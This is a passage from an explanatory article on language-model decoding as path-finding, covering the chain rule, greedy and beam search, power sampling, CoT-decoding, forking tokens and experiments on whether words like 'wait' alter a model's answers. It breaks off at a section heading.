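# Text generation as path-finding, and whether phrases such as "wait" change a language model's course

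## How next-token probabilities form a tree of possible texts

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small unit, or token, at a time. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program around the model picks one, appends it and runs the model again. Every text the model could write in reply to a question is therefore a path through a tree, and researchers often describe text generation as path-finding or search.

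Some also argue that certain phrases steer the search. Developers train reasoning models to write out long working before they answer, and this working often includes words such as "wait", "hmm", "actually" and "alternatively". These words might help by shifting probability towards other lines of reasoning. Experimenters have tested this idea by regenerating texts from chosen points, adding or blocking the words, and reading the numbers inside the models. These tests all rely on a few ideas from probability.

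### Tokens, prefixes and the chain rule

Text is divided into tokens, each of which is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Common words are usually single tokens, while rarer ones are split into pieces. *Prompting Is Programming* (Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev, 2022) gives the example "She sells seashells by the seashore.", which has eleven tokens, with "seashells" split into "seas", "hell" and "s". The model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. These probabilities add up to 1 and are called the next-token distribution. They depend on the whole text so far (the prefix), which includes the user's question (the prompt).

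The probability of a complete text follows by multiplication. This is the chain rule, in which the vertical bar means "given":

P(text) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × … × P(last token | prompt and all earlier tokens)

Take a toy model that receives the question "Is 91 prime?" and always replies in two words, each of them a single token. The right answer is no, because 91 = 7 × 13. Suppose the model has these probabilities:

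| First token | Second token, given the first | Probability of the whole reply |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" (0.60) | "certainly" (0.40) | 0.24 |
| "Yes" (0.60) | "probably" (0.35) | 0.21 |
| "Yes" (0.60) | "indeed" (0.25) | 0.15 |
| "No" (0.40) | "composite" (0.90) | 0.36 |
| "No" (0.40) | "unfortunately" (0.10) | 0.04 |

The probabilities of the five replies add up to 1. Those of the three replies that begin with "Yes" add up to 0.60, which is the probability of "Yes". In any such tree, the probability of reaching a token equals the total probability of all the complete texts that continue from it. The totals match because the chain rule computes each text's probability from the next-token probabilities. The model does not look ahead to list the later texts and add up their probabilities.

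The tree for a real language model is far too large to write down. A vocabulary of b tokens and a text of d steps give b^d paths, and *Uncertainty-Guided Optimization on Large Language Model Search Trees* (Grosse, Wu and colleagues, 2024) puts b at roughly 32,000 to 256,000. In an example from *Beam Search*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, a vocabulary of only 10,000 tokens gives 10^40 possible ten-token sequences, more than any foreseeable computer could evaluate.

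### Why the likeliest next token can miss the likeliest text

The simplest way to pick tokens is greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step. In the toy tree it picks "Yes" and then "certainly", a reply with probability 0.24, although the most likely whole reply is "No, composite", at 0.36. "Yes" is the more likely first token only because three moderately likely replies begin with it, and their probabilities add up. Greedy decoding needs little computation, since it evaluates one distribution per step, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that in practice it very rarely yields the text with the highest overall probability.

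Temperature, a common setting for how random a model's output is, does not solve the problem. Sampling at temperature 1/α raises each next-token probability to the power α and rescales the results to add up to 1. With α = 2, "Yes" gets a weight of 0.36 and "No" a weight of 0.16, so the chance of "Yes" rises from 60% to 69%. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) propose raising the probability of each whole text to the power α instead, and they call the result the power distribution. In the toy tree, the squared probabilities of the "Yes" replies sum to 0.1242 and those of the "No" replies to 0.1312, so "No" becomes slightly more likely, at 51%.

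*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) expresses the difference between power sampling and temperature as a correction factor. To find a candidate token's factor, raise the probability of each possible completion after that token to the power α, then add the results. For "No" the factor is 0.90² + 0.10² = 0.82, and for "Yes" it is 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.345. Multiplying 0.16 by 0.82 and 0.36 by 0.345 gives the power-sampling weights, 0.1312 and 0.1242. The factor is larger when one completion dominates than when the probability is spread over several. Temperature leaves the factor out, so it ignores how probability is distributed among the completions that follow a token. Nobody can compute the factor exactly for a real model, because there are too many possible completions to sum over.

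A likely text is not necessarily true. The most likely reply in the toy tree is correct only because the example was designed that way.

### Entropy, outcome distributions and pass rates

Entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, measures in bits how spread out a next-token distribution is. The sum runs over the probabilities p of all possible next tokens. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and 1 bit when two tokens each have probability 1/2. Grosse and colleagues use this spread in designing a search method. Where the distributions concentrate on a few tokens, the search can be greedy because another path is unlikely to become more probable than the current best one. Where they are more spread out, the search needs to explore more paths.

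The next token can be uncertain even when it won't affect whether the answer is right. In the toy tree, the entropy is 0.97 bits at the first token, 0.47 bits after "No" and 1.56 bits after "Yes". It is highest after "Yes", but every reply that begins with "Yes" is wrong whichever word comes next.

To see which tokens affect the answer, an experimenter samples many continuations from one prefix and counts the final answers. These counts give the prefix's outcome distribution, and the share of correct answers is its pass rate. From the bare question, the toy model answers "yes" 60% of the time and "no", the correct answer, 40% of the time, so the pass rate is 40%. It falls to 0% after the token "Yes" and rises to 100% after "No". "Yes" is called a forking token because replacing it with another likely token sharply changes the outcome distribution.

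Pass rates measured this way have sampling error. With 100 continuations and a true pass rate of 40%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points. A difference of two or three points between two prefixes could therefore easily be due to chance, and far more samples would be needed to tell.

### Sampling, outside search and in-context search

The idea of text as a branching tree predates reasoning models. In *Multiversal views on language models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) describe language models as "multiverse generators". Sampling repeatedly from the same text produces different continuations, each of which can branch again. In some stretches the next words are almost certain, while at other points the text could go several ways. An essay titled "Language models are multiverse generators" makes the same comparison. According to a LessWrong post, *link to language models are multiverse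 generators*, the writer Janus wrote the essay, which introduced Loom, a tool for exploring such branches by hand.

The tree picture explains little by itself, because any program that repeatedly chooses among options, such as a chess engine, has a tree of this kind. A fuller explanation has to describe how the program moves through the tree, and people use the word "search" for at least three different processes.

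Chatbots ordinarily generate text by **sampling**, which means drawing one token at random at each step according to the next-token distribution. Two common variants are top-k sampling, which restricts the draw to the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling, which restricts it to the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold p. According to Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, sampling is now more common than beam search for open-ended text because its output is more varied. They list sampling among the "heuristic search algorithms", but it finds a path only in a weak sense, because it follows a single path without generating the continuations that other tokens would have led to or comparing complete texts.

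**Outside search** adds a program that keeps several paths and compares them. Beam search, the classic example, extends each of the K best partial texts by every possible token, ranks the results by their total probability so far and keeps the best K. Xiao and Zhu say that values of K between 2 and 5 are usually enough. With K = 2 in the toy tree, beam search keeps both "Yes" and "No" after the first step, scores all five replies and returns "No, composite". In a wider tree, it could still miss the most probable text, because a text with an improbable start can drop out of the best K before its probable continuation appears.

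Tree search can also work on pieces of text larger than tokens. In tree of thoughts, each node holds a sequence of reasoning steps in words. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) describes a separate search agent that keeps the list of open branches and decides which to extend. The language model proposes next steps and may also estimate how promising a branch is, but it keeps no memory of the search between calls. This is path-finding in the full sense, and the search agent carries it out.

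Karan and Du's method is called a sampler, but it is also a form of outside search. It cuts finished text at a random point, regenerates the rest, and then keeps or rejects the new version according to how probable the two versions are. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it brought base models (models trained only to predict text) close to the accuracy of versions trained by reinforcement learning, without any further training. On some other tasks, the base models did better than those versions. Talwar and colleagues dispute the explanation for these gains. They found that such samplers do not reach the power distribution with realistic amounts of computing. They also recovered most of the gains with a much simpler procedure, which runs several samples side by side and at regular intervals keeps and duplicates the most probable partial texts. On that evidence, the benefit comes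 from comparing several paths and keeping the more probable ones, which does not happen when a model samples a single text.

During **in-context search**, a model writes an attempt, criticises it and tries again, all within one text that keeps the failed attempts. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) contrasts this with parallel sampling, where each attempt starts afresh, and with explicit tree search, which removes failed branches from the text. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes an early way of training the behaviour. Researchers trained a model on texts that each joined several wrong solutions to a correct one, putting into a single sequence a search that would otherwise generate many solutions and keep the best. Accuracy rose by nearly 6–7% as the number of earlier attempts in the text grew, and then levelled off.

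In-context search can count as one path or many, depending on the tree. In the tree of tokens, a text with three failed attempts and a success is a single path from root to leaf, because the model cannot delete a token once the program has appended it. Wolf and colleagues use a tree whose nodes are steps of a solution, and in that tree the same text visits four paths. The model "backtracks" by writing more tokens that resume the problem from an earlier step. The failed attempts remain in the prefix and affect every later probability, which can improve the next attempt, but the chain rule does not guarantee this. Wolf and colleagues work out mathematically when failed attempts help.

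### Three claims about "wait"

In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, an essay on self-correction as a figure of speech, Boggia (2026) gives the popular account of "wait". He argues that when a model writes "wait, let me reconsider", the words change the context and so shift the probabilities of later tokens towards alternative lines of reasoning, although the model has "no representation of 'changing one's mind'". He adds, citing earlier research, that models often cannot correct their own reasoning without an outside signal and may make their answers worse when asked to try.

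Three separate claims are mixed together in accounts of this kind:

1. Any added token changes what follows.
2. Words such as "wait" change the final answer more than a neutral word would.
3. The model itself weighs alternatives.

A language model's next-token distribution depends on the prefix, so adding any token leads to a different node of the tree, with its own distribution. The change may be tiny, and it may disappear long before the answer. Because this dependence on the prefix is built into the model and applies equally to "the" or a stray comma, no experiment is needed to show that "wait" changes what follows, and the fact that it does is not evidence that "wait" is special.

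The claim about final answers does need evidence, and the right test compares a word such as "wait" with a neutral filler such as "Next," which doesn't suggest reconsideration. Without that control, experimenters can't separate the word's effect from the effect of interrupting or lengthening the text. The result also depends on whether they measure the pass rate or the distribution of answers. A word that moves a quarter of the continuations from one wrong answer to another changes the distribution considerably but not the pass rate.

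We cannot tell from a model's answers whether it weighs alternatives. A word could redirect a text simply because a different approach tends to follow that word in the training data, without the model comparing any options. A model could also compare options internally and write nothing that shows it. Boggia denies that models make such comparisons internally, but his experiments do not test this, because they count figures of speech and do not examine a model's internal states.

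### Observing "wait" and forcing it

The obvious way to test whether "wait" helps is to collect a model's answers and compare those that contain the word with those that do not. This can give the wrong sign. Suppose that 70% of a model's runs are on easy problems. There it writes "wait" 10% of the time and is right 90% of the time either way. The other 30% are on hard problems, where it writes "wait" 60% of the time and the word lifts accuracy from 20% to 40%. In 1,000 runs the counts are:

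| Problems | Runs with "wait" | Of these, correct | Runs without "wait" | Of these, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (700 runs) | 70 | 63 | 630 | 567 |
| Hard (300 runs) | 180 | 72 | 120 | 24 |
| All | 250 | 135 (54%) | 750 | 591 (78.8%) |

In this example, "wait" never lowers the chance of a right answer. Answers with the word are right 54% of the time and answers without it 78.8% of the time because most of the runs that contain it are on hard problems and most of the runs that lack it are on easy ones.

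Intervening gives a different result. If an experimenter forces the word into every run, accuracy is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 40% = 75%. If the experimenter blocks it in every run, accuracy is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 20% = 69%, which is 6 percentage points lower. Accuracy without intervention is 72.6%, so an experimenter who only forced the word would measure a gain of 2.4 points, and one who only blocked it would measure a loss of 3.6 points.

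Even the 6-point effect may not be specific to "wait". If forcing "Next," into every run raised accuracy on the hard problems to 30%, the total would be 72%, and half of the apparent effect would come from inserting any word. The example also assumes that a forced "wait" works as well as one the model writes unprompted, which may be false. If the forced word lowered accuracy on easy problems from 90% to 85%, the total would fall to 71.5%, below the model's score without forced words.

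Real models show a similar pattern. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) counted reflection words in the output of two small reasoning models and found more of them on harder sets of problems. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, accuracy fell as the count rose. The paper takes this as a reason to train models to reflect less, but in the toy example, a word that only ever helps also correlates negatively with accuracy. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that the effect of the working's length also depended on difficulty. Length made little difference on easy questions, where accuracy stayed high, or on the hardest ones, where it stayed low. It mattered on questions that a model could solve some of the time, so an average over all questions can hide its effect.

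One remedy is to compare several answers to the same question, which holds its difficulty fixed. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) did this and still found that accuracy was generally higher when the working was shorter and a smaller share of it was spent on review. The pattern was stronger on harder mathematics questions, while the link with review was weak on a set of graduate-level science questions. This is better evidence than a raw comparison, but it does not show that review does harm, because an early mistake could lead both to more review and to a wrong answer. To rule that out, an experimenter has to generate continuations from the same prefix, including any mistake in it, with and without a word such as "wait".

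## Finding reasoning among less likely first words

Changing the first word of the answer is a simple way to compare continuations of the same prefix. Wang and Zhou (2024) did this in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, using language models that usually answered arithmetic questions straight away and often got them wrong. After some of the less likely first words, the models wrote out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and often reached the right answer.

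### How CoT-decoding works

Wang and Zhou call their method CoT-decoding, after the initials of "chain of thought". The prompt contains the question in a plain question-and-answer format, with no worked examples and no request for working. A program then does the following:

1. It takes the k most likely first tokens, normally with k = 10.
2. It continues each one by greedy decoding, which gives ten complete texts.
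3. It finds the final answer in each text, for instance the last number.
4. It measures how clearly the model preferred each answer's tokens to the alternatives, and returns the answer with the highest score.

The score is a gap between probabilities. At each token of the answer, the program subtracts the probability of the second most likely token from that of the most likely one. It then averages over the n tokens of the answer:

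Δ = (1/n) × Σ [p(most likely token) − p(second most likely token)]

If an answer consisted of the tokens "6" and "0", with gaps of 0.50 and 0.90, Δ would be 0.70.

In one of the paper's examples, a speaker has 3 apples, the speaker's father has 2 more than that, and the question asks for the total. The right answer is 3 + 5 = 8. The small open model Mistral-7B produced these texts, among others:

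| Rank of first token | What the text does | Answer | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives a bare number | 5 | 0.227 |
| 2 | Repeats the question | none | 0.722 |
| 3 | States a total in a sentence | 5 | 0.317 |
| 4 | Gives the father 5 apples and adds the speaker's 3 | 8 | 0.956 |
| 9 | Works out 3 + 2 = 5, then 3 + 5 = 8 | 8 | 0.931 |

Greedy decoding returns 5. CoT-decoding returns 8, because the fourth text has the largest gap. The program discards texts that end in a question mark, including the second. Once a text has stated both amounts, few numbers other than 8 fit, which probably explains the larger gaps in the texts that include working.

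Accuracy depends heavily on the score used to choose among the generated texts. Wang and Zhou compared several scores on the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, using Google's PaLM-2 Large. Greedy decoding got 44% right. Generating ten texts and keeping the most probable one got 37%, and correcting for length raised this to 51%. Keeping the text with the largest gap got 72%, and in 88% of cases that text contained written working. A majority vote can also fail. On a question about discounted glasses, most of the texts shown in the paper answered 60 with gaps below 0.06, while the tenth-ranked first token led to a worked solution with the correct answer, 64, and a gap of 0.994.

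### Gains and limits

The next table shows accuracy on GSM8K, MultiArith (multi-step arithmetic problems), and "year parity" (whether a celebrity was born in an even or odd year). The instruction-tuned model had further training to follow instructions.

| Model | Benchmark | Greedy decoding | CoT-decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, pre-trained | GSM8K | 9.9% | 25.1% |
| | MultiArith | 14.3% | 45.7% |
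| | Year parity | 35.0% | 66.0% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | GSM8K | 31.2% | 38.2% |
| | MultiArith | 37.8% | 66.5% |
| | Year parity | 62.2% | 73.5% |
| PaLM-2 Large, pre-trained | GSM8K | 34.8% | 63.2% |
| | Year parity | 57.0% | 95.0% |

Ordinary sampling found these solutions much less often. On GSM8K, the pre-trained Mistral-7B scored between 4.9% and 7.5% with three common sampling settings, 6.7% with beam search, and 12.9% with a vote among ten sampled answers. The model's first token usually started a direct answer, so sampling rarely led to anything else.

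Telling a model in the prompt to show its working could have a similar effect while generating only one text. With this instruction, PaLM-2 Large scored 75.1% on GSM8K, well above its 63.2% with CoT-decoding, but Mistral-7B scored only 17.5%, below its 25.1% with CoT-decoding. Combining the instruction with a version of CoT-decoding that adds up the gaps for each answer gave the best results, 87.0% for PaLM-2 Large and 48.4% for Mistral-7B.

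The gains shrank as problems needed more steps. When PaLM-2 Large had to track a coin through two possible flips, CoT-decoding raised accuracy from 70% to 94%. With four possible flips, accuracy rose only from 48% to 55%. Wang and Zhou found correct reasoning among the top ten texts when a solution took one or two steps, but much less often when it took three or more.

The solutions began with one of the ten most likely first tokens and then followed the model's top choice at every later step. Step-by-step solutions were therefore already close to the default path in models that answered directly. Showing only that a correct solution exists somewhere in the tree would mean little, because a model gives every possible text some probability.

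A separate program compared the texts, and the model wrote each one without access to the other nine. The search therefore happened outside the model, and the experiment does not show that the models weighed these solutions against the direct answers. The experiment also does not test the effect of words such as "wait", because the program chose first tokens by rank, regardless of their meaning.

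### Branching where the next token is uncertain

The first token is not always the best place to branch. When Wang and Zhou tried later positions, texts that had opened with a wrong number seldom reached the right answer, but on the year parity task a branch in the middle could still lead to it. *GCoT-Decoding* (2026) reports that the top-ranked first tokens often lead to clusters of similar wrong solutions. Its method spreads its choices of first token over lower ranks. It also goes back and branches at the first point where the model's confidence drops.

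*Entropy-Tree* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses entropy to choose where to branch. The program samples normally until it reaches a position whose entropy is above the 80th percentile. High entropy can reflect just a choice between "the" and "it", so the program also tests how strongly the most likely token attends to any one earlier token. If the position passes both tests, the program starts a separate branch from each of the most likely tokens. It stops branching when the tree has 20 leaves (endpoints), then finishes each branch by sampling.

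Wei and colleagues compared the 20 leaves with 20 independent samples, using three Qwen2.5 models and seven sets of problems. They counted a problem as solved if any of the 20 answers was right (pass@20). Entropy-Tree did better in 15 of the 21 comparisons, tied in four and did worse in two. On the 2025 AIME problems, the smallest model scored 36.7% with Entropy-Tree and 23.3% with independent samples, though that is a difference of four problems out of 30. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 85.6% with Entropy-Tree, down from 88.4% with independent samples.

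In a test with the smallest model on MATH-500, branching at high-entropy positions did better than branching at random positions at the same rate. This supports the idea that high entropy helps to locate useful alternatives. However, pass@20 counts a question as solved if any of 20 answers is correct, so a higher score shows that the tree contained more correct answers but does not show whether the model could have recognised them. On multiple-choice questions, a more varied set of 20 answers can also include the right one by luck.

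### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

Karan and Du revise a single text instead of growing a tree. They aim to sample from the power distribution introduced earlier, with exponent α. Suppose a model can answer a question in only two ways, path A with probability 2/3 and path B with probability 1/3. With α = 4, the powers are 16/81 and 1/81, which rescale to 16/17 (94%) and 1/17 (6%). Sharpening therefore raises accuracy from 67% to 94% if A is correct, but lowers it from 33% to 6% if B is correct. The method helps only where the model already tends to give correct texts higher probability than wrong ones.

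In this example, a program could reach the sharpened distribution by holding one path and repeatedly having the model generate a replacement. If the program holds B and the model generates A, the program always switches. If it holds A and the model generates B, it switches with probability (1/2)³ = 1/8. The exponent is 3 rather than 4 because the model already generates A twice as often as B. In the long run, the program holds A 16/17 of the time.

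For real texts, Karan and Du generate the answer in blocks of 192 tokens. After each block, the program makes ten attempts to cut the text at a random point and rewrite what follows. On average, this generates 8.84 times as many tokens as writing the answer once. They compared the results with those of the same models after RL, which here means training that rewards a model's own solutions when their final answers are correct. The RL versions had trained on mathematics, so MATH-500 is close to their training data, while HumanEval contains programming problems.

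| Model | Benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| | HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| | HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH-500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| | HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

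Low temperature alone, without any rewriting, accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained on MATH-500. The most striking lead over RL, on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini, is partly due to a poor RL run that left the model worse at programming than before.

Wang and Zhou found that the most probable of ten texts was a poor choice, which may seem to conflict with these results. The results probably differ because Wang and Zhou's models often gave answers without reasoning, which are short and so tend to have high total probability. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote about 600 tokens per answer on MATH-500, so the texts compared there were mostly worked solutions.

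A random cut often falls in the middle of a calculation, where rewriting changes only details. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points*, instead cut where entropy has just jumped. To check that such jumps mark real choices, they regenerated MATH-500 solutions 16 times from each of several positions. The number of different final answers averaged 63% of the number of attempts at positions with the largest jumps and 47% at those with the smallest, so answers varied even where entropy jumped least. Their sampler beat random cuts in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, by 0.1 to 5.9 points. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) also concentrates rewriting on high-entropy positions.

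Power sampling has done less well against RL on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with sampling at temperature 0.6, a stronger baseline than Karan and Du's ordinary sampling. On MATH-500, power sampling raised the scores of three base models by 2.4 to 3.5 points, which was 18% to 27% of the gain from RL. On AIME problems, it brought no consistent gain. Qwen3-4B-Base with power sampling scored 9.6% on the 2024 problems and 13.8% on the 2025 ones, while the RL version scored about 23% on both. The share of AIME responses with no final answer also rose with power sampling, from 12.2% to 22.4%.

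Changing only the first word helped that model more. Its RL version usually began with "Alright", so Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to start with the same word and let it generate the rest. Over 120 AIME problems, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, about 35% of the gain from RL. The word carries no information about the problem, so the improvement presumably comes from the kind of text that tends to follow it. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the base model's score varied between 8.2% and 10.3% across runs, and forcing "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found a larger effect, with a fixed opening recovering most of the gain from RL.

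### When one token changes the greedy path

A small change in probabilities can redirect greedy decoding without any search. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, studied the bias of language models towards tokens that are common in their training data. A model computes its scores for the possible next tokens from a final vector, which is a long list of numbers. Liu and colleagues found that one direction in the space of these vectors corresponds closely to how common each token is. Shrinking the vector's component along that direction weakens the bias.

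In one problem, a boy called Aku invites 4 friends to his birthday, and the children share 75 cookies equally. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote "There are 4 friends", then a comma, and went on to divide 75 by 4 and round the result to 18. After "friends", the token "invited" had a probability of about 16%, but the comma ranked higher. When the researchers cut the bias to 65% of its normal strength, "invited" ranked first. The model then counted Aku as a fifth child and reached the correct answer, 15.

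Across 1,536 GSM8K problems, the same setting corrected 66 wrong answers and made 39 right ones wrong, raising accuracy from 87.7% to 89.4%. Changes of the same size in a random direction did not help. Liu and colleagues repeated the test on nine models and found a statistically significant gain in only two, even though they chose the best setting for each model after seeing the results.

They call their examples "illustrative trajectories, not a causal mediation analysis". The weaker bias applied to every token of the new text, so changes other than the switch from a comma to "invited" may also have mattered.

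## Resampling a text from each token and each sentence

To measure how one token affects an answer, an experimenter has to keep the earlier text fixed, change the token and let the model finish many times. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) applied this method at every position of a text. Its figures are mostly of historical interest because they come from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old, but researchers have since used the method on newer models.

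### How Forking Paths Analysis works

The procedure has four steps:

1. A program generates one answer by greedy decoding, which becomes the base path.
2. At each position, the program lists up to ten of the most likely tokens, leaving out any with a probability below 5%.
3. For each listed token, it takes the base path up to that position, appends the token and has the model write 30 continuations.
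4. A second language model reads each continuation and extracts the final answer.

The results give two outcome distributions. Let R(s) be a list with a 1 for the answer that continuation s reaches and a 0 for every other answer. For a token w at position t:

o(t, w) = Σ P(continuation s | prefix, w) × R(s), summed over continuations s

o(t) = Σ P(w | prefix) × o(t, w), summed over tokens w

The first formula gives the distribution of answers that follow one particular token. The second averages these distributions over the possible tokens, weighted by each token's probability. In the toy tree, o(1, "No") is 100% "no", while o(1) is 60% "yes" and 40% "no". For a real model, sampled continuations approximate the full set of possible ones.

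Bigelow and colleagues looked for sudden changes in o(t) along the base path. They reduced each distribution to a single number, its distance from the distribution at the start of the text. They then fitted a statistical model that divides the resulting curve into straight segments and allows jumps between segments. The model estimates the probability that the curve contains at least one jump, or change point, and where the jump lies. The table shows how often they found one with at least 90% confidence.

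| Task | What the model has to do | Texts with a change point |
|---|---|---|
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | 43% |
| HotpotQA | Answer questions that combine several facts | 32% |
| AQuA | Solve multiple-choice word problems | 30% |
| GSM8K | Solve grade-school word problems | 27% |
| StoryCloze | Write a story with one of two given endings | 7% |
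| CoinFlip | Say whether a coin is still heads up | 0% |

With about 30 texts per task, a rate of 30% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so the order of the middle tasks means little. The sample was small because each base path took about a million tokens.

A second measure covers the tokens that the model could have written but did not. At each position, the researchers added up the probabilities of all alternatives that would have shifted the outcome distribution by more than a set threshold. With two possible answers, this threshold corresponds to a shift from 50–50 to about 92–8. They also estimated the chance of generating the whole text without sampling any such token. If the risk is 1.5% per token, a text of 100 tokens has only a 22% chance of avoiding them all. The average chance of avoiding them was between 13% and 33%, depending on the task.

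These survival figures probably exaggerate how fragile the answers were. The CoinFlip average of 20% means that four in five sampled texts would contain a token that sharply shifts the answers. If so, answers sampled from the start of a CoinFlip text should have varied widely, but the researchers describe most of that task's outcome distributions as static.

### A wrong name at token 34

One HotpotQA question required the model to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The right answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common one among continuations from the early part of the text. At token 34, greedy decoding chose "Mia", the beginning of "Mia Sara", an actress born in 1967. From then on, nearly all continuations ended with Mia Sara. Continuations with "Robin" in the same place led to a completely different set of answers. Looking only at the end of the text would have shown almost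 100% confidence in the answer, although confidence at the first token was only about 40%.

Some change points are less interesting because they only mark where the model writes its answer. In a physics question from MMLU, the outcome distribution collapsed when the model wrote the result, 9.8 m/s². The digit "9" had a probability of 54% and "8" had 29%, and the right option was 8.9. LastLetter texts often stayed uncertain until the final letters for the same reason, which helps explain why that task ranks first in the table.

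Forks at tokens with no obvious bearing on the answer are harder to explain. In a GSM8K problem about electricity use, an opening bracket after "weekly consumption" led mostly to the answer $3,528, while another token led mostly to $504. The right answer, $21, was the most common at the start but later disappeared. *The Direction of Ignorance* gives similar examples from the newer Llama-3.2-3B. In one, greedy decoding put a full stop after "$20 to copy", and the solution left out the ten copies of a manuscript. In another, it opened the solution with "The" instead of "Each", and the solution left out a period of 24 weeks.

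Bigelow and colleagues found almost no correlation between a token's probability and the probability of a change point at that token, and the slight correlation was positive, so sampling improbable tokens does not account for the forks. High entropy does not reliably mark a fork either. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a choice between "company" and "company's".

### Separating forks from sampling noise

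With only 30 continuations per token, the outcome distribution varies by chance from token to token. Bigelow and colleagues got false change points in texts whose answers barely varied, and adjusted their statistical model by hand to suppress them. It was therefore unclear how much of the remaining variation was real.

Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Forking Fast* by sampling far more continuations. An AI agent called Silico carried out the research and wrote the first draft under human direction. The study used 100 MMLU questions and two models with 8 billion parameters, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. With 1,000 continuations for each likely token, the curves became smooth almost everywhere, and sharp jumps remained at only a few positions. These jumps are therefore real forks, while most of the small movements in experiments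 with fewer samples are noise.

The noise was also as large as chance predicts. If a share p of continuations reaches some answer, an estimate of p from S continuations has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/S). For p = 50%, that is 11 percentage points with 20 continuations and 1.6 points with 1,000. The error should therefore shrink in proportion to 1/√S, which gives a slope of −0.5 on logarithmic axes. The measured slope was −0.49.

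This regularity makes it possible to estimate the distribution from fewer continuations. The program first finds the probable jumps, then pools the answers from neighbouring positions that have no jump between them, since the true distribution changes slowly there, if at all. With 30 continuations at every token, the smoothed curve was as accurate as an unsmoothed curve from 7.3 times as many. With 30 at every fourth token, the factor was 3.3, and for the reasoning model, which the team resampled at every sentence, it was 3.1. With 100 continuations, smoothing helped little or not at all.

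The savings are smaller at the forks, which most researchers want to find. Smoothing was slightly worse than the raw data near jumps that changed at least 20% of the answers. Resampling at intervals of 16 tokens or more tended to miss forks altogether.

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, tested seven open models with up to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They generated 64 continuations from every token and counted a sudden fall in the pass rate as a "cliff" if it exceeded 10 percentage points plus 1.645 standard errors, a threshold of 18 to 24 points. They found 709 cliff tokens in 358 of 1,610 texts.

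Testing every token of every text will produce some false positives, so the researchers checked the cliffs by sampling new continuations of incorrect texts from just before and just after the first cliff token. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, a set of grade-school problems, the pass rate was 60% without the token and 23% with it. Between 38% and 82% of cliff tokens, depending on the model, were the model's most probable token, so greedy decoding would not have avoided them.

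Cliffs did not always coincide with mistakes, and about a third of the texts with a cliff still reached the right answer. On one competition problem, Qwen3-4B's pass rate fell from 69% to 34% at one token and later from 44% to 16% at another. Neither token was the arithmetic error, a wrong value of 443. The pass rate rose to 80% once the model wrote "But wait" and started to correct its arithmetic. This is a single text, and the researchers did not try a neutral filler in the same place, so it is unclear how much the phrase contributed to the recovery.

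Developers have used the same idea to produce training data. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a search for "pivotal tokens", which sharply raise or lower the chance of success. The search uses a form of binary search to avoid resampling from every token. It can miss a pivotal token if the pass rate rises and falls repeatedly, as it did in the Qwen3-4B text.

### Why correct texts contain rises

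Some rises in the pass rate result from selection. According to the formula for o(t), the pass rate before a token is the weighted average of the pass rates after each possible token. The average change at any step is therefore zero over all the texts a model might write.

The balance disappears among texts that end correctly. Suppose the pass rate is 50%, and the model is equally likely to write sentence A, which raises it to 80%, or sentence B, which lowers it to 20%. Of the texts that end correctly, 80% contain A and 20% contain B, so their average pass rate after the sentence is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) proves in general that the average pass rate among texts that end correctly never falls from one token to the next.

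A correct text that began with a 50% pass rate must therefore gain 50 points somewhere, so a rise after "wait" is weak evidence that the word helped. It is more informative to know whether the gain is concentrated in a few places and what the model would otherwise have written there.

### Counterfactual importance of sentences

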